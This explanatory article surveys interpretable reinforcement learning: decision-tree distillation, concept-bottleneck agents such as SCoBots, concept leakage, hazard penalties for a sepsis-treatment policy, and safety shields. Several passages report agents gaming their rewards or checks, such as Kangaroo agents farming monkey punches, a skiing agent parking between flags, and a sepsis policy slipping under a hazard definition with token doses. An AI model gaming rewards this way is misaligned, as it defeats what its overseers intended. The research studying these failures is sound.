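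4. Train a new tree on those examples and repeat.

At the end, VIPER keeps the best tree from any round. Step 1 matters because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states the teacher never visits, and a dataset of the teacher's own runs would contain no examples of how to recover.

In step 3, each state s has the weight

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return that the teacher expects from that state and min Q(s, a) is the return after the worst possible action. Suppose the pole is almost upright, the expected return is 90 and the worst push would lower it to 88. The weight is 2. If the pole is about to tip, the two figures might be 70 and 5, which gives a weight of 65. The second state is then more than 30 times as likely to appear in the training examples, so the tree spends its limited number of tests where they matter.

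VIPER's trees were about a tenth the size of those from DAGGER, an earlier imitation method, and still earned perfect reward in the cases the 2018 paper reports. The paper's main aim was to make policies easier for programs to verify, which doesn't require trees short enough for people to read. Marton and colleagues point out that VIPER's trees can have 1,000 nodes. When they used a simpler relative of VIPER and limited the distilled trees to five layers of tests, the trees averaged −197 on the lunar lander, compared with 241 for the teacher.

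A student can also inherit its teacher's failures. Vos and Verwer compared methods on 17 tasks, limiting every tree to 16 leaves. On a navigation task, the teacher network and VIPER's tree both scored 0, while a tree trained directly scored 49.3. When the teacher was good, VIPER often did better than the direct method. On the pendulum, for example, VIPER scored −207 and the direct method scored −628.

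Topin, Milani and colleagues warn in *Iterative Bounding MDPs* that a distilled tree can be "arbitrarily worse" than the original policy. They add that it can be needlessly large because it copies complicated network behavior that doesn't affect the reward.

If engineers replace the network with the tree, people can read the policy that runs. If they instead keep the network for its higher reward and use the tree to explain it, the reliability of the explanation depends on fidelity, meaning how closely the tree matches the network's behaviour.

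A common measure of fidelity is the share of states in which the two policies choose the same action, but a high share can be misleading. A tree that agrees with a network 99 percent of the time would disagree with it about five times, on average, in a 500-step cart-pole episode. If the disagreements were independent, the two would agree throughout fewer than 1 percent of episodes. Most of these differences might be harmless, but one at the wrong moment could drop the pole. This is how Qian and colleagues' copy of a lunar-lander network could match 78 percent of the network's actions and earn less than half its return.

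A tree meant to replace the network also needs different training from one meant to explain it. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* (2021) trains the tree for cumulative reward instead of matching the network's actions. This suits a replacement, since there is no need to copy the network's mistakes. In an explanation, a tree that avoids those mistakes would hide what an inspector wants to see.

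### Policies as programs

A policy can also be a short program. In program synthesis, engineers define a small language, such as one with sensor readings, comparisons and basic arithmetic, and a computer searches it for a program that performs well. Marton and colleagues cite Verma and colleagues (2018) as an example of this approach. The expert's knowledge lies mainly in the choice of language. If a cart-pole language has no term for the pole's angular velocity, no program in it can use that quantity directly.

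The program is the policy if engineers run it in place of the network, as Kohler and colleagues did with their editable Atari programs. Fidelity is again a problem if a network still chooses the actions and the program only describes it, because the program may not match what the network does.

More recently, engineers have used language models to write policies as code. Expert knowledge can then enter the policy through a written description of the task, without being translated into weights. Readers can see the whole policy if the code is fixed and runs as written, but only part of it if the code calls a neural network to recognise objects or the language model rewrites the code during the task.

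### Training the readable policy directly

Several groups avoid the conversion by keeping the policy readable throughout training. Topin and colleagues do this by changing the task. Before each real action, their agent can take "information-gathering" actions, each of which compares one feature with one value. The policy network receives only the limits these comparisons establish, not the features' exact values. In cart-pole, the agent might first test whether the pole leans right. If it does, the network's input shows only that the angle is above zero, and the network must choose another test or a push.

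Under this restriction, the network can respond only to the answers so far, so engineers can run it on every possible sequence of answers and write down a decision tree that matches it exactly. A small penalty for each test discourages large trees. On a task about building items in the right order, Topin and colleagues' trees were about four levels deep and VIPER's about six, with practically the same reward. Topin and colleagues also designed a road task so that pruning a large tree would not give the best small one. Their best version averaged 49.2 out of a possible 50 on this task, compared with 46.3 for VIPER. Marton and colleagues object that the extra actions make learning harder, which limits the method to very simple tasks.

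Marton and colleagues' own method, SYMPOL, chooses each action with a decision tree whose yes-or-no tests each check one feature. Rounding a test's result to yes or no would normally block gradient training, so SYMPOL ignores the rounding when it calculates updates to the tree, then applies it again before the next action. People can therefore read the same tree that earned the reward during training.

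To check this, Marton and colleagues compared each policy's reward in training with the reward of its readable version, using Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. A value above 0.8 counts as large. The value was 3.1 for discretised soft trees, 2.5 to 3.4 for distilled trees and −0.02 for SYMPOL.

*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (Marton, 2026) describes the result as interpretable reinforcement learning "without information loss". The phrase refers to training the tree directly, which removes the mismatch between the trained policy and the readable one. The tree can still perform worse than a neural network. On the lunar lander, SYMPOL scored −57, the best of the readable policies, while the neural network scored 241.

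Readers can more safely act on what they find in a tree when it exactly matches the policy. Marton and colleagues trained a tree to cross a small grid to a goal that was always in the same corner, while avoiding lava. When they read the tree, they saw that the agent avoided lava and kept an empty space to its left, which amounts to following the wall, but had not learned to look for the goal. As they expected, the agent got stuck when they moved the goal and the lava. Training on random layouts fixed the problem. The researchers had chosen a task designed to expose this kind of failure, so they knew what to look for. With a distilled tree, they could not have been sure whether the fault was in the original policy or the copy.

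Vos and Verwer's method, DTPO, repeatedly replaces the whole tree. It starts with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability. In each round, it runs the current tree for 10,000 steps, calculates which action probabilities should rise or fall, and fits a new tree to the adjusted probabilities. It keeps the new tree only if that improves the training objective. Every ten rounds, it makes a copy with only one action in each leaf and tests that copy. The best copy becomes the final policy, so people read the same tree that was tested.

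On cart-pole, DTPO averaged 493.8 out of 500, compared with 367.1 for VIPER and 492.6 for the better of two neural networks. Vos and Verwer print a successful tree with four paths. The tree pushes the cart left if the pole is leaning and turning left, and pushes it right if the pole is leaning and turning right. A harder version of the task, in which the pole starts by hanging down, needed a tree that they admit may be too large to interpret exactly, but they could still see that it treated the left and right sides of the track almost symmetrically.

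Rule ensembles can also be trained directly. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretable Reinforcement Learning via Rule Ensembles*, give each action its own set of if-then rules. Every rule whose condition holds adds its weight to that action's score, and the policy takes the action with the highest score. For pushing right in cart-pole, one rule might add 5 if the pole leans right and another might subtract 3 if the cart is near the right edge. If both apply, pushing right scores 2, which the reader can compare with the score for pushing left. During training, the program repeatedly removes the rule with the smallest weight, recalculates the other weights and searches for a better replacement.

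In *Neural+Symbolic Approaches for Interpretable Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) use rules to choose actions and a neural network, called the critic, to estimate how well the policy is doing so that training can improve the rules. They report that this matched or exceeded representative methods on seven tasks. The critic isn't used to choose actions after training, so its opacity doesn't prevent anyone from reading the policy. As in the 2025 version, the rules a reader sees are the ones that choose the actions, but the reader has to add up all the rules that apply rather than follow one path.

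None of these direct methods begins with an expert's rules. DTPO starts from a single undecided leaf, and the rule ensembles learn their conditions from the data. The policies are readable because their form is limited, and the expert mostly contributes the list of features that the rules can use. Vos and Verwer chose tasks with informative features, such as a pole's angle, and avoided images, where each feature is one pixel's value.

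## Expert concepts as the policy's inputs

Experts can also supply named features when a policy's raw input is an image, by means of a concept layer. This is a stage of the policy whose values are named quantities, such as the height of a ball, and every decision has to pass through it. If g turns the input x into concept values and f chooses the action from those values alone, then

action = f( g(x) )

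Researchers first developed this design to classify images, where most concepts describe a single object. Games depend more on where objects are relative to one another. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) adapted the design to Atari games in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* and used it to find a previously unknown fault in agents that play Pong. Their result is the strongest evidence so far that people can find a serious fault by reading a policy.

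### From screen to objects to actions

Delfosse and colleagues call their agents Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents, or SCoBots, because they have two concept layers in a row. The first layer lists the objects in each frame, with each object's category (such as "ball"), current and previous positions, size, colour and sometimes orientation.

The second layer holds relations, which the program calculates from the objects using formulas. These include the distance between two objects along each axis, and an object's speed and velocity. Suppose the ball in Pong moves from (96, 118) to (100, 120) in one frame, and the player's paddle is then at (140, 90), with heights measured down from the top of the screen. The ball's velocity is (4, 2), its speed is about 4.5 pixels per frame, and it is 30 pixels below the paddle. Training doesn't change the formulas, so anyone can check the results by hand.

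A small neural network then learns to choose actions from the relations. Delfosse and colleagues use VIPER to distil the network into a decision tree, which plays the game. In one state of a skiing game, for example, the tree steers right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away horizontally.

The tree depends heavily on the second layer. When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relations, the tree versions got worse on six of nine games, but the network versions got clearly worse on only one. A tree that checks one value at a time can't subtract one position from another to get a distance, as a network can.

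Experts can change the agent by deleting objects, properties, relations or actions, or by using the relations to define extra rewards. Delfosse and colleagues call agents changed this way "guided".

They report that SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary deep agents, which learn from pixels, on all nine games. However, they trained the agents for only 20 million frames. Their deep agent averaged 790 points on Kangaroo, whereas one that Delfosse and other colleagues later trained for ten times as long scored about 13,500. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether concept layers would lower scores if agents trained for longer.

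### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In Pong, two players move paddles up and down to return a ball, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The best possible result is 21, and random play gets about −20.7. The unguided SCoBots averaged 17.2, which gave no reason to suspect a problem.

Delfosse and colleagues then followed the tree's decision in one state. The tree used the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. They found that the opponent is programmed to follow the ball with a small delay. They ran a random agent for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 99.6 percent. An agent that lines up with the opponent's paddle is therefore almost always lined up with the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the paddle may even have been the more reliable guide,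 because the ball flickers on the screen.

To test this explanation, the researchers made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play.

The deep agents had the same weakness, but their importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output, had looked sensible. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as Weitkamp and colleagues had also found in 2018. A viewer could reasonably conclude that the agent was following the ball and aiming past the opponent. The maps correctly marked the opponent's paddle as important, but they couldn't show that the agent was using it to locate the ball.

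Repeating the maps throughout training shows the order in which objects become important to an agent, but still not what the agent uses each one for. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed agents as they learned custom versions of Pong. Their attention moved from the displayed scores to the ball, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own, which was when their performance improved.

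Delfosse and colleagues repaired the SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects. The repaired agents averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 for the faulty ones, and could also play against the invisible opponent. Someone who saw only the normal scores could not have told the two groups apart.

Deleting the opponent also prevents the agent from aiming away from it. The researchers found that the agent could still win by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach. They also tried giving agents an extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball. These agents didn't rely on the opponent, although they could still see it.

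The case shows that a readable policy can give people a specific suspicion to test, which the deep agents' maps and high scores had not done. But the tree alone didn't establish the fault, because following the opponent works very well in ordinary Pong. The researchers also had to work out why the opponent's position was useful and then change the game to see what happened without it.

The conditions were also unusually favourable. The people who inspected the tree had built the system, knew the game and could modify it, so their success is weak evidence that other readers would have noticed the problem. A tool called OCAtari extracted the list of objects from the game's memory, so the list was nearly perfect. A robot with a camera would need a trained detector to produce such a list, and the detector would probably be much harder to inspect than the tree.

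### The kangaroo that stayed downstairs

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to the top floor, where monkeys are holding her joey. She also gets points for punching monkeys, which Delfosse and colleagues say earns more in total than climbing. Their unguided agents tended to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys.

The researchers added a reward for progress toward the joey. It encourages moving up the building and moving left or right on each floor, depending on the route. The guided agents then completed the level in every evaluation, while the unguided and deep agents did not.

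The guided agents also scored more of the game's own points, averaging 4,050 compared with 2,777 for the unguided agents. So the unguided agents' strategy was poor even when measured by the game score they had learned from. The extra reward may not explain the whole improvement, since the guided agents also had fewer concepts and actions to deal with.

Kangaroo is weaker evidence than Pong that reading a policy is useful, because anyone who watched the unguided agent play could have seen that it didn't climb. The named concepts were more useful for fixing this behavior, because an expert could write the new reward in terms of the kangaroo's position and movement, which would have been much harder with raw pixels.

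Expert rewards can go wrong too. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent according to its distance from the two flags of the next gate, and it learned to stop between them. After they added a reward for speed, the agent had an average score of −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human and −17,098 for random play.

### Finding shortcuts by making games easier

The Pong fault is an example of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a cue that works during training but isn't what the task is about. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) looked for more cases by changing Atari games, mostly in ways that should make them easier. They tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games, without further training. They also had 128 people practise one game each and then play both the original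 and a variation.

The table gives typical scores before and after four of the changes. PPO and IMPALA are common methods for training deep agents. The IMPALA agents used a more complex network.

| Change to the game | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still after returning the ball | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
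| Freeway: all cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People improved on 13 of the 15 games in the human study. The agents usually started with much higher scores but often lost most of them. In Kangaroo, for example, an agent that has learned to earn points by punching monkeys loses that source of points when there are no monkeys.

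Concept layers reduced the drop in performance but didn't eliminate it. SCoBots had the smallest overall drop, at 20 percent, and lost less than 30 percent on nine of 15 games. Changes of colour had little effect on the agents that worked with objects, but all of these agents scored zero in the safe version of Kangaroo.

Some agents avoided the worst effects of the Pong shortcut without anyone reading their policies. IMPALA lost only three points, and an agent given a simplified image showing just the objects dropped from 18 points to 12. Changing the game also revealed faults in agents with no readable parts, which supports the case for relying on tests instead of inspection. However, a drop in score doesn't identify the cause, and someone has to think of the right change to test. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues chose the Pong variation because earlier work on SCoBots had already exposed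 the reliance on the opponent.

How experts express a concept can matter as much as which concepts they choose. Most object-based agents receive each object's position on the screen. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues, 2026) instead subtracts the position and velocity of one chosen object, the anchor, from those of every other object. With the player as the anchor, "the cauldron is at (3, 9)" becomes "the cauldron is five pixels to the player's right". The agent can then learn a single response that applies wherever that arrangement occurs on the screen.

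Across 13 Atari games, this raised the score of one type of network from 0.54 to 1.10, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human level. It also cut the network's performance loss on modified games from 30 percent to 4 percent. A deep agent that learned from pixels lost only 7 percent on the same modifications, so an agent doesn't need named objects to cope with them.

An expert has to know which anchor will help the agent learn. In a game of tag, agents made 22.4 catches per episode when Derstroff and colleagues used the player as the anchor, but only 0.7 when they used an irrelevant moving object. Both sets of inputs had accurate names and contained the distances between all the objects.

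### Extra information inside a concept

A reader of a concept-based policy assumes that a concept's value contains only what its name suggests. This is true of the SCoBots' distances, which come from fixed formulas. It may not be true when a neural network learns to produce the concepts, because training can lead the network to encode other useful information in the same values, which researchers call leakage.

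Suppose a cart-pole policy has a concept called "pole leans right" with a value between 0 and 1. When the pole leans right, the network might produce 0.9 if the cart is near the centre but 0.7 if it is near the edge. A reader would take both values to mean "yes", but the second part of the policy could learn to respond to them differently, and so use the cart's position without any concept for it. If a person corrected 0.7 to 1, they would also erase the information that the cart is near the edge.

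Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. There is leakage about the task if

I( predicted concept ; answer ) > I( true concept ; answer )

They illustrate it with a task whose answer is "yes" if either of two concepts is true. If the concepts are independent and each is true half the time, the true value of the first provides 0.31 bits of information about the answer. A predicted value of the first concept that fully revealed the answer would provide 0.81 bits, so 0.5 bits would have leaked. Concepts can also leak information about one another.

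In their experiment, leakage grew when training put little weight on predicting the concepts correctly. With a very low weight, the value of the first concept strongly predicted both the answer and the other concept. Leakage was impossible when they trained the concept predictor separately and rounded its outputs to yes or no.

High accuracy doesn't rule out leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that a value can predict its concept well and also contain other information. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) notes that leakage can be hard to detect because it doesn't lower a model's performance.

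Some designs also let information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) describes models that give the final stage a second, unnamed summary of the input, and adds that restricting them to the concepts can make them much less accurate. Delfosse and colleagues left such a bypass out of SCoBots to keep them understandable, but note that an earlier concept-based multi-agent system offered it as an option.

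A low leakage score can therefore be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four types of image classifier, and one scored 0.0017 for leakage about the task, while the others scored between 0.05 and 0.11. The low-scoring model predicted its answer from the image, not from its concepts, so reading the concepts would not explain its answers even though they were clean.

Most of this evidence comes from image classifiers. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tested for leakage in reinforcement learning by replacing every concept estimate with its true value at each step. If the estimates had carried important information beyond the concepts themselves, the agents' rewards should have fallen sharply, but they fell only slightly. This suggests there was little leakage, although the replacement also corrected errors in the estimates, which could have offset part of the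 drop in rewards.

A leakage test checks whether an input carries information beyond what the true concept carries. The Pong agents would have passed, because the true position of the opponent's paddle already reveals almost exactly where the ball is. The input's name was accurate, but readers couldn't tell from it what the policy used the paddle's position for.

One way to study a concept's role is to interfere with it and see what changes. *Prism* (2026) did this with a Go-playing agent that assigns each position to one of its concepts. When the researchers replaced the agent's moves with random legal ones wherever concept C16 was active, its win rate against the program GnuGo fell from 100 to 51.8 percent. C16 was active in 15.4 percent of positions, and random moves in that many positions could hurt any good player. The test therefore shows that those positions matter, but not what C16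 means.

### Errors in the detector

A concept value can also be wrong. To imitate an imperfect detector for SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues gave each object a 5 percent chance of being missed and shifted positions at random, typically by about 3 pixels in each direction. The agents learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo.

That is a good result for the network version of SCoBots, the only version tested this way. It doesn't show that the readable trees would handle detection errors as well. A tree's tests have sharp thresholds, so a small error can send a decision down a different branch. If the detector misses each object independently, a test of the distance between two objects will be missing at least one of them 9.75 percent of the time.

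The agents also trained with the noise present, so they could adapt to it. The errors were random, whereas a real detector might fail repeatedly in the same situation, such as whenever the ball passes in front of a bright background. Two years later, Derstroff and colleagues still assumed perfect object detection and left the effect of detection quality to future work.

Newer systems such as LICORICE can get the concept values from a vision-language model, so people don't have to label examples by hand. *CDE* (2025) uses these outputs as noisy training signals because it treats them as too unreliable to feed directly into the policy. This can make the policy more robust, but a reader can no longer explain an action by looking up the model's concept values.

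### Concepts missing from the list

An expert may also leave out something the agent needs. In the SCoBots paper, Delfosse and colleagues acknowledge that a list of objects is not enough for Ms. Pac-Man, where the player has to navigate a maze. A ghost ten pixels away may be harmless for the moment because a wall is in between, so a reader given the accurate distance might still misjudge the danger.

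The effect of leaving information out of the concepts depends on how the concepts are computed. If they come from fixed formulas, the policy has to act without the missing information and may perform worse. If a network learns the concepts, the missing information can leak into them. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. If the model learns to encode signs of spread in the value for tumour grade, a doctor who corrects the grade will change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade's medical meaning.

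The maze results of Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues only partly fit the first case. Their agent that saw only the objects scored 5,195 on the original Ms. Pac-Man and 281 in a different maze, where random play scored about 200. An agent that can't see walls can do little more than learn routes for one maze. But the PPO agent could see the walls and did almost as badly, so the missing concept of walls can't fully explain the result.

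Choosing concepts automatically would reduce reliance on an expert's memory. Raman and colleagues count a concept as relevant if, without it, the agent would treat states that need different actions as the same. Their algorithm recovered hand-chosen sets, and correcting concepts while the agent was running helped more when the algorithm had chosen them. In Pong, however, it would be hard to choose between the ball and the opponent's paddle by this criterion, because either one almost always identifies the right action in the normal game. An expert would still have to know which one the agent should follow.

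## Expert limits on behaviour: penalties, shields and safety models

Experts can often say what must not happen even when they can't explain how to do a task well. Engineers can use that knowledge to discourage an action by deducting a penalty from the reward, or to block it by putting a shield between the policy and the environment.

An agent weighs a penalty against the other rewards it expects. Suppose a delivery robot expects a return of 60 from running across a road and 20 from using a footbridge. A penalty of 30 for crossing the road lowers that return to 30, so the robot still crosses. A penalty of 50 would lower it to 10, and the robot would use the footbridge. A shield removes crossing the road from the available actions, so the robot can't do it however high the expected return.

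### Penalties for hazardous sepsis treatment

The AI Clinician is a reinforcement learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Trained on intensive-care records, it chooses among 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward was positive if a patient was alive after 90 days and negative if the patient had died, so it did not mark any particular dose as dangerous.

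*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) uses expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazards. In the table, arterial pressure is the average pressure in the arteries. Venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in circulation. Both are in millimetres of mercury.

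| Hazard | Patient's condition | Hazardous treatment | How often clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressors and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 |
| Overtreated high pressure | Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 |
| Low pressure and probably too little fluid | Arterial pressure at most 55, venous pressure at most 5 | No fluids | 356 of 661 |
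| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres accumulated | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 |

The researchers deducted 30 points for every recorded decision that matched a hazard, then trained a new policy with Q-learning. They found by trial and error that a deduction of 30 was needed to change the policy.

Clinicians made a hazardous choice at 21,489 of the 984,269 decision points in the records, or 2.2 percent. (One choice can match two hazards, so the counts in the table add up to more than this total.) The original AI Clinician made a hazardous choice at 20,079 points and the retrained version at 18,929, or 1.9 percent.

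Festor and colleagues describe this as a 12 percent reduction from the clinicians' figure. More than half of that reduction came from the original policy, which had no penalty. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original policy's hazardous choices, or about 6 percent.

### Why most of the hazardous choices remained

A penalty of 30 changes a decision only if the hazardous option was less than 30 points ahead, and training on the clinical records could easily have produced a larger lead. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of cases, and Festor and colleagues found that they did so more often when patients were otherwise fairly well. Such patients tend to survive, so an agent trained on the records can learn to associate withholding treatment with survival.

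The researchers also looked for a penalty large enough to change the policy, which is a lower standard than eliminating the hazards. They note that developers could tune each penalty further. A very large penalty might remove more hazardous choices, but it could also push the agent towards treatments that are poor for reasons the four definitions don't cover.

Some of the choices may not have been mistakes. For example, doctors sometimes deliberately raise blood pressure after bleeding around the brain, and the records probably include some dying patients whose doctors had decided not to treat their low blood pressure. The definitions still count these decisions as hazardous, so zero hazardous decisions may not be the right target.

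An agent can also avoid a penalty without solving the problem behind it. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressors more often, which Festor and colleagues interpret as a possible correction of untreated low blood pressure. They may be right, but any dose, however small, takes a decision outside the first definition, and the study did not assess whether patients would have done better.

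The researchers also estimated each policy's value from the records. The median was 99.5 for the original policy, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the clinicians. Only the retrained policy's score included deductions for hazards, so the 9.5-point difference between the two AI policies does not measure how much performance was lost by making the policy safer. For example, a policy that earns 95 without deductions and makes one hazardous choice for every ten patients would score about 92 with a 30-point penalty, even if it treated every patient the same way.

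Festor and colleagues point out that the new reward was bound to give a lower figure. But for the same reason, comparing the two figures can't show that retraining left performance intact, as they conclude. That would require scoring both policies with the same reward.

A doctor can read the four definitions and disagree with them, and the researchers say there is no clear threshold for low or high blood pressure. But the definitions are part of the training reward and don't appear in the finished policy. To learn which patients the policy would still leave untreated, someone has to run it on patient data and count them, as the researchers did.

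### What it would take to block the same choices

All four definitions of a hazardous recommendation use only the patient's current condition and the proposed dose. A program could therefore check each recommendation and reject any that met a definition, which would reduce the number of hazardous recommendations to zero without retraining.

The hospital would first have to settle several questions that a penalty leaves open. It would need exact thresholds, since a patient at 54 would come under the rule and one at 56 would not. It would need a way to exempt patients whose doctors want unusual treatment, and a rule for what to recommend in place of a rejected dose. It would also need reliable readings, but Festor and colleagues call venous pressure a poor measure of how much fluid a patient has.

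Even then, the program would guarantee only that no recommendation matched the definitions. It would not guarantee that a patient's blood pressure stayed in a safe range, because that depends on how the patient responds over the following hours. To block doses that lead to danger later, engineers would need a safety model that predicts those responses. When the researchers did this work, no simulation of sepsis was good enough.

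### How a program computes a shield

Where engineers do have a safety model, a program can work out the limits for them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, by Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, illustrates this with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and must learn to keep energy use low.

The specification requires that the tank never run dry or overflow, and that the valve stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The researchers write it in temporal logic, in which G means "always" and X means "at the next step". The first two requirements are

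G(level > 0) and G(level < 100)

The safety model contains what engineers know about the water. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out. The model leaves out the heater's energy use, which does not affect whether the tank overflows.

The program then treats the problem as a game against an environment that may do anything the model permits:

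1. Mark every state that violates the specification.
2. Mark every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could force it into a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until there are no more states to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, allow only the actions that cannot lead to a marked one.

For the tank, this produces a rule that the valve may not open when the level is above 93 litres. An opened valve must stay open for three seconds, during which up to 6 litres could enter and none might leave. From 93 litres the level could reach 99, which is allowed, but from 94 it could reach 100. By a similar calculation, an open valve may not close until the level reaches 4 litres. The program, not an engineer, derived both numbers from the specification and the flow rates by solving a game with 602 states.

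The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. In both cases it interferes only when the model includes a possible route to a violation.

Alshiekh and colleagues also compared blocking unsafe actions with penalising them heavily. Their robot had to visit coloured squares on a small grid without hitting a wall or standing on a bomb for more than two steps in a row. The shielded robot and an unshielded robot with ordinary penalties both reached the best reward, but an unshielded robot with large penalties never did. Only the unshielded robots had episodes with negative rewards. On this task, then, increasing the penalty worsened the robot's performance and still didn't prevent violations while it learned.

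### Shields that accept some risk

A shield designed for the worst case can leave an agent with very few permitted actions. If a gust of wind could always blow a drone into a building, the only safe choice may be to stay on the ground. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses a safety model with probabilities. For each action, a program calculates the chance of a violation within a set number of steps, assuming that the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action if that chance is too high.

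"Too high" can mean above a fixed limit, such as 5 percent. Jansen and colleagues instead compare each action with the safest one available. They allow action a if

δ × risk(a) ≤ risk(safest action)

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ at 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one. If the safest action carries a 2 percent risk, the shield allows anything up to 4 percent, and if the safest carries 40 percent, it allows up to 80 percent. This guarantees that the agent always has at least one action. But a person who knows only the value of δ can't tell how much danger the shield will accept.

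The main test was Pac-Man. The full game has about 10⁵⁰ states, but the dots the player eats don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, and leaving them out cuts this to about 10¹². The researchers estimated how the ghosts move by watching them in smaller mazes. In the smallest test maze, with one ghost, the shield raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 percent. In the largest, with four ghosts, the agent never won with or without the shield, although the shield raised its average score from −129 to 340. The shield covered only the next ten steps, and the ghosts could take longer than that to surround the player.

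A shield that checks each action separately can also let the total risk exceed its limit. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review article, gives an example in which the total risk over four steps must not exceed 10 percent. Action A is safe, and action B carries a 6 percent risk each time. The shield allows B at every step, because B followed only by A carries a risk of 6 percent, which is within the limit. An agent that chooses B all four times has a total risk of 1 − 0.94⁴, or about 22 percent.

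A probabilistic shield with a 10 percent threshold doesn't necessarily keep the agent's chance of causing harm at or below 10 percent, even when the safety model is perfect. A stricter shield could keep track of risks already taken, but the review describes such shields as conservative and hard to compute.

### What the guarantee depends on

A shield guarantees that the agent will not violate the specification, provided that the specification covers everything people want to prevent, the safety model covers everything the environment can do, the system correctly identifies its current state, and the shield stays on. A probabilistic shield also needs the correct probabilities.

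Suppose a robot has to take ten steps along an icy ledge, and engineers estimate a 1 percent chance of slipping off at each step. The chance of at least one slip is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 0.096, or 9.6 percent

With a limit of 10 percent, the shield lets the robot go. If the true chance of slipping is 5 percent, the risk is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 0.401, or 40 percent

The shield still calculates 9.6 percent and lets the robot go. Its arithmetic is correct, and its output would not show that the estimate was wrong.

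A shield that accepts no risk depends less on such estimates. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2023) proved that if the specification only lists things to avoid, the safety model doesn't need correct probabilities. It can include events that never happen, as long as it doesn't omit any that can. (If the agent must also reach a goal, the model has to contain exactly the right set of possible events.) On the icy ledge, such a shield would forbid the walk whether the chance of slipping was 1 percent or 5 percent, and would fail only if the engineers had left slipping out of the model.

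This caution lowers the agent's reward. In the review's own demonstration, a drone delivered packages in a wind that had a 5 percent chance of pushing it off course. With a limit of 3 or 5 percent, the drone learned to fly between two buildings, keeping a small distance from the walls. With a limit of zero, it flew all the way around them and received less reward.

The safety proof covers only environments that fit the model. In their game, Alshiekh and colleagues therefore count any departure from the model as a win for the shield. If a pump failure sent 5 litres a second into the water tank, the tank could overflow without contradicting the proof.

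Mistakes about the current state have the same effect. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a shield can keep a system out of every state labelled "collision" but can't ensure that a camera recognises the obstacle. If the camera misses it, even a correct rule can fail because the shield is applying it to the wrong state.

### Reading the limit

A shield's specification can be short enough for anyone who knows the notation to read, but the shield a program computes from it is often much harder to read. Engineers usually store the shield as a table that lists the allowed actions for every state. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) describes these tables as almost as hard to understand as the neural networks they restrict, because a table doesn't show why an action is unsafe.

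Their remedy is to explain the shield with several small trees:

1. The first tree sorts situations into four groups: safe (every action is acceptable), critical (only some are), dangerous (none are, but nothing has gone wrong yet) and unsafe (the violation has happened).
2. For a critical or dangerous situation, a second tree shows which actions the shield allows.
3. For a blocked action, a third tree shows the likeliest ways in which it would lead to a violation.

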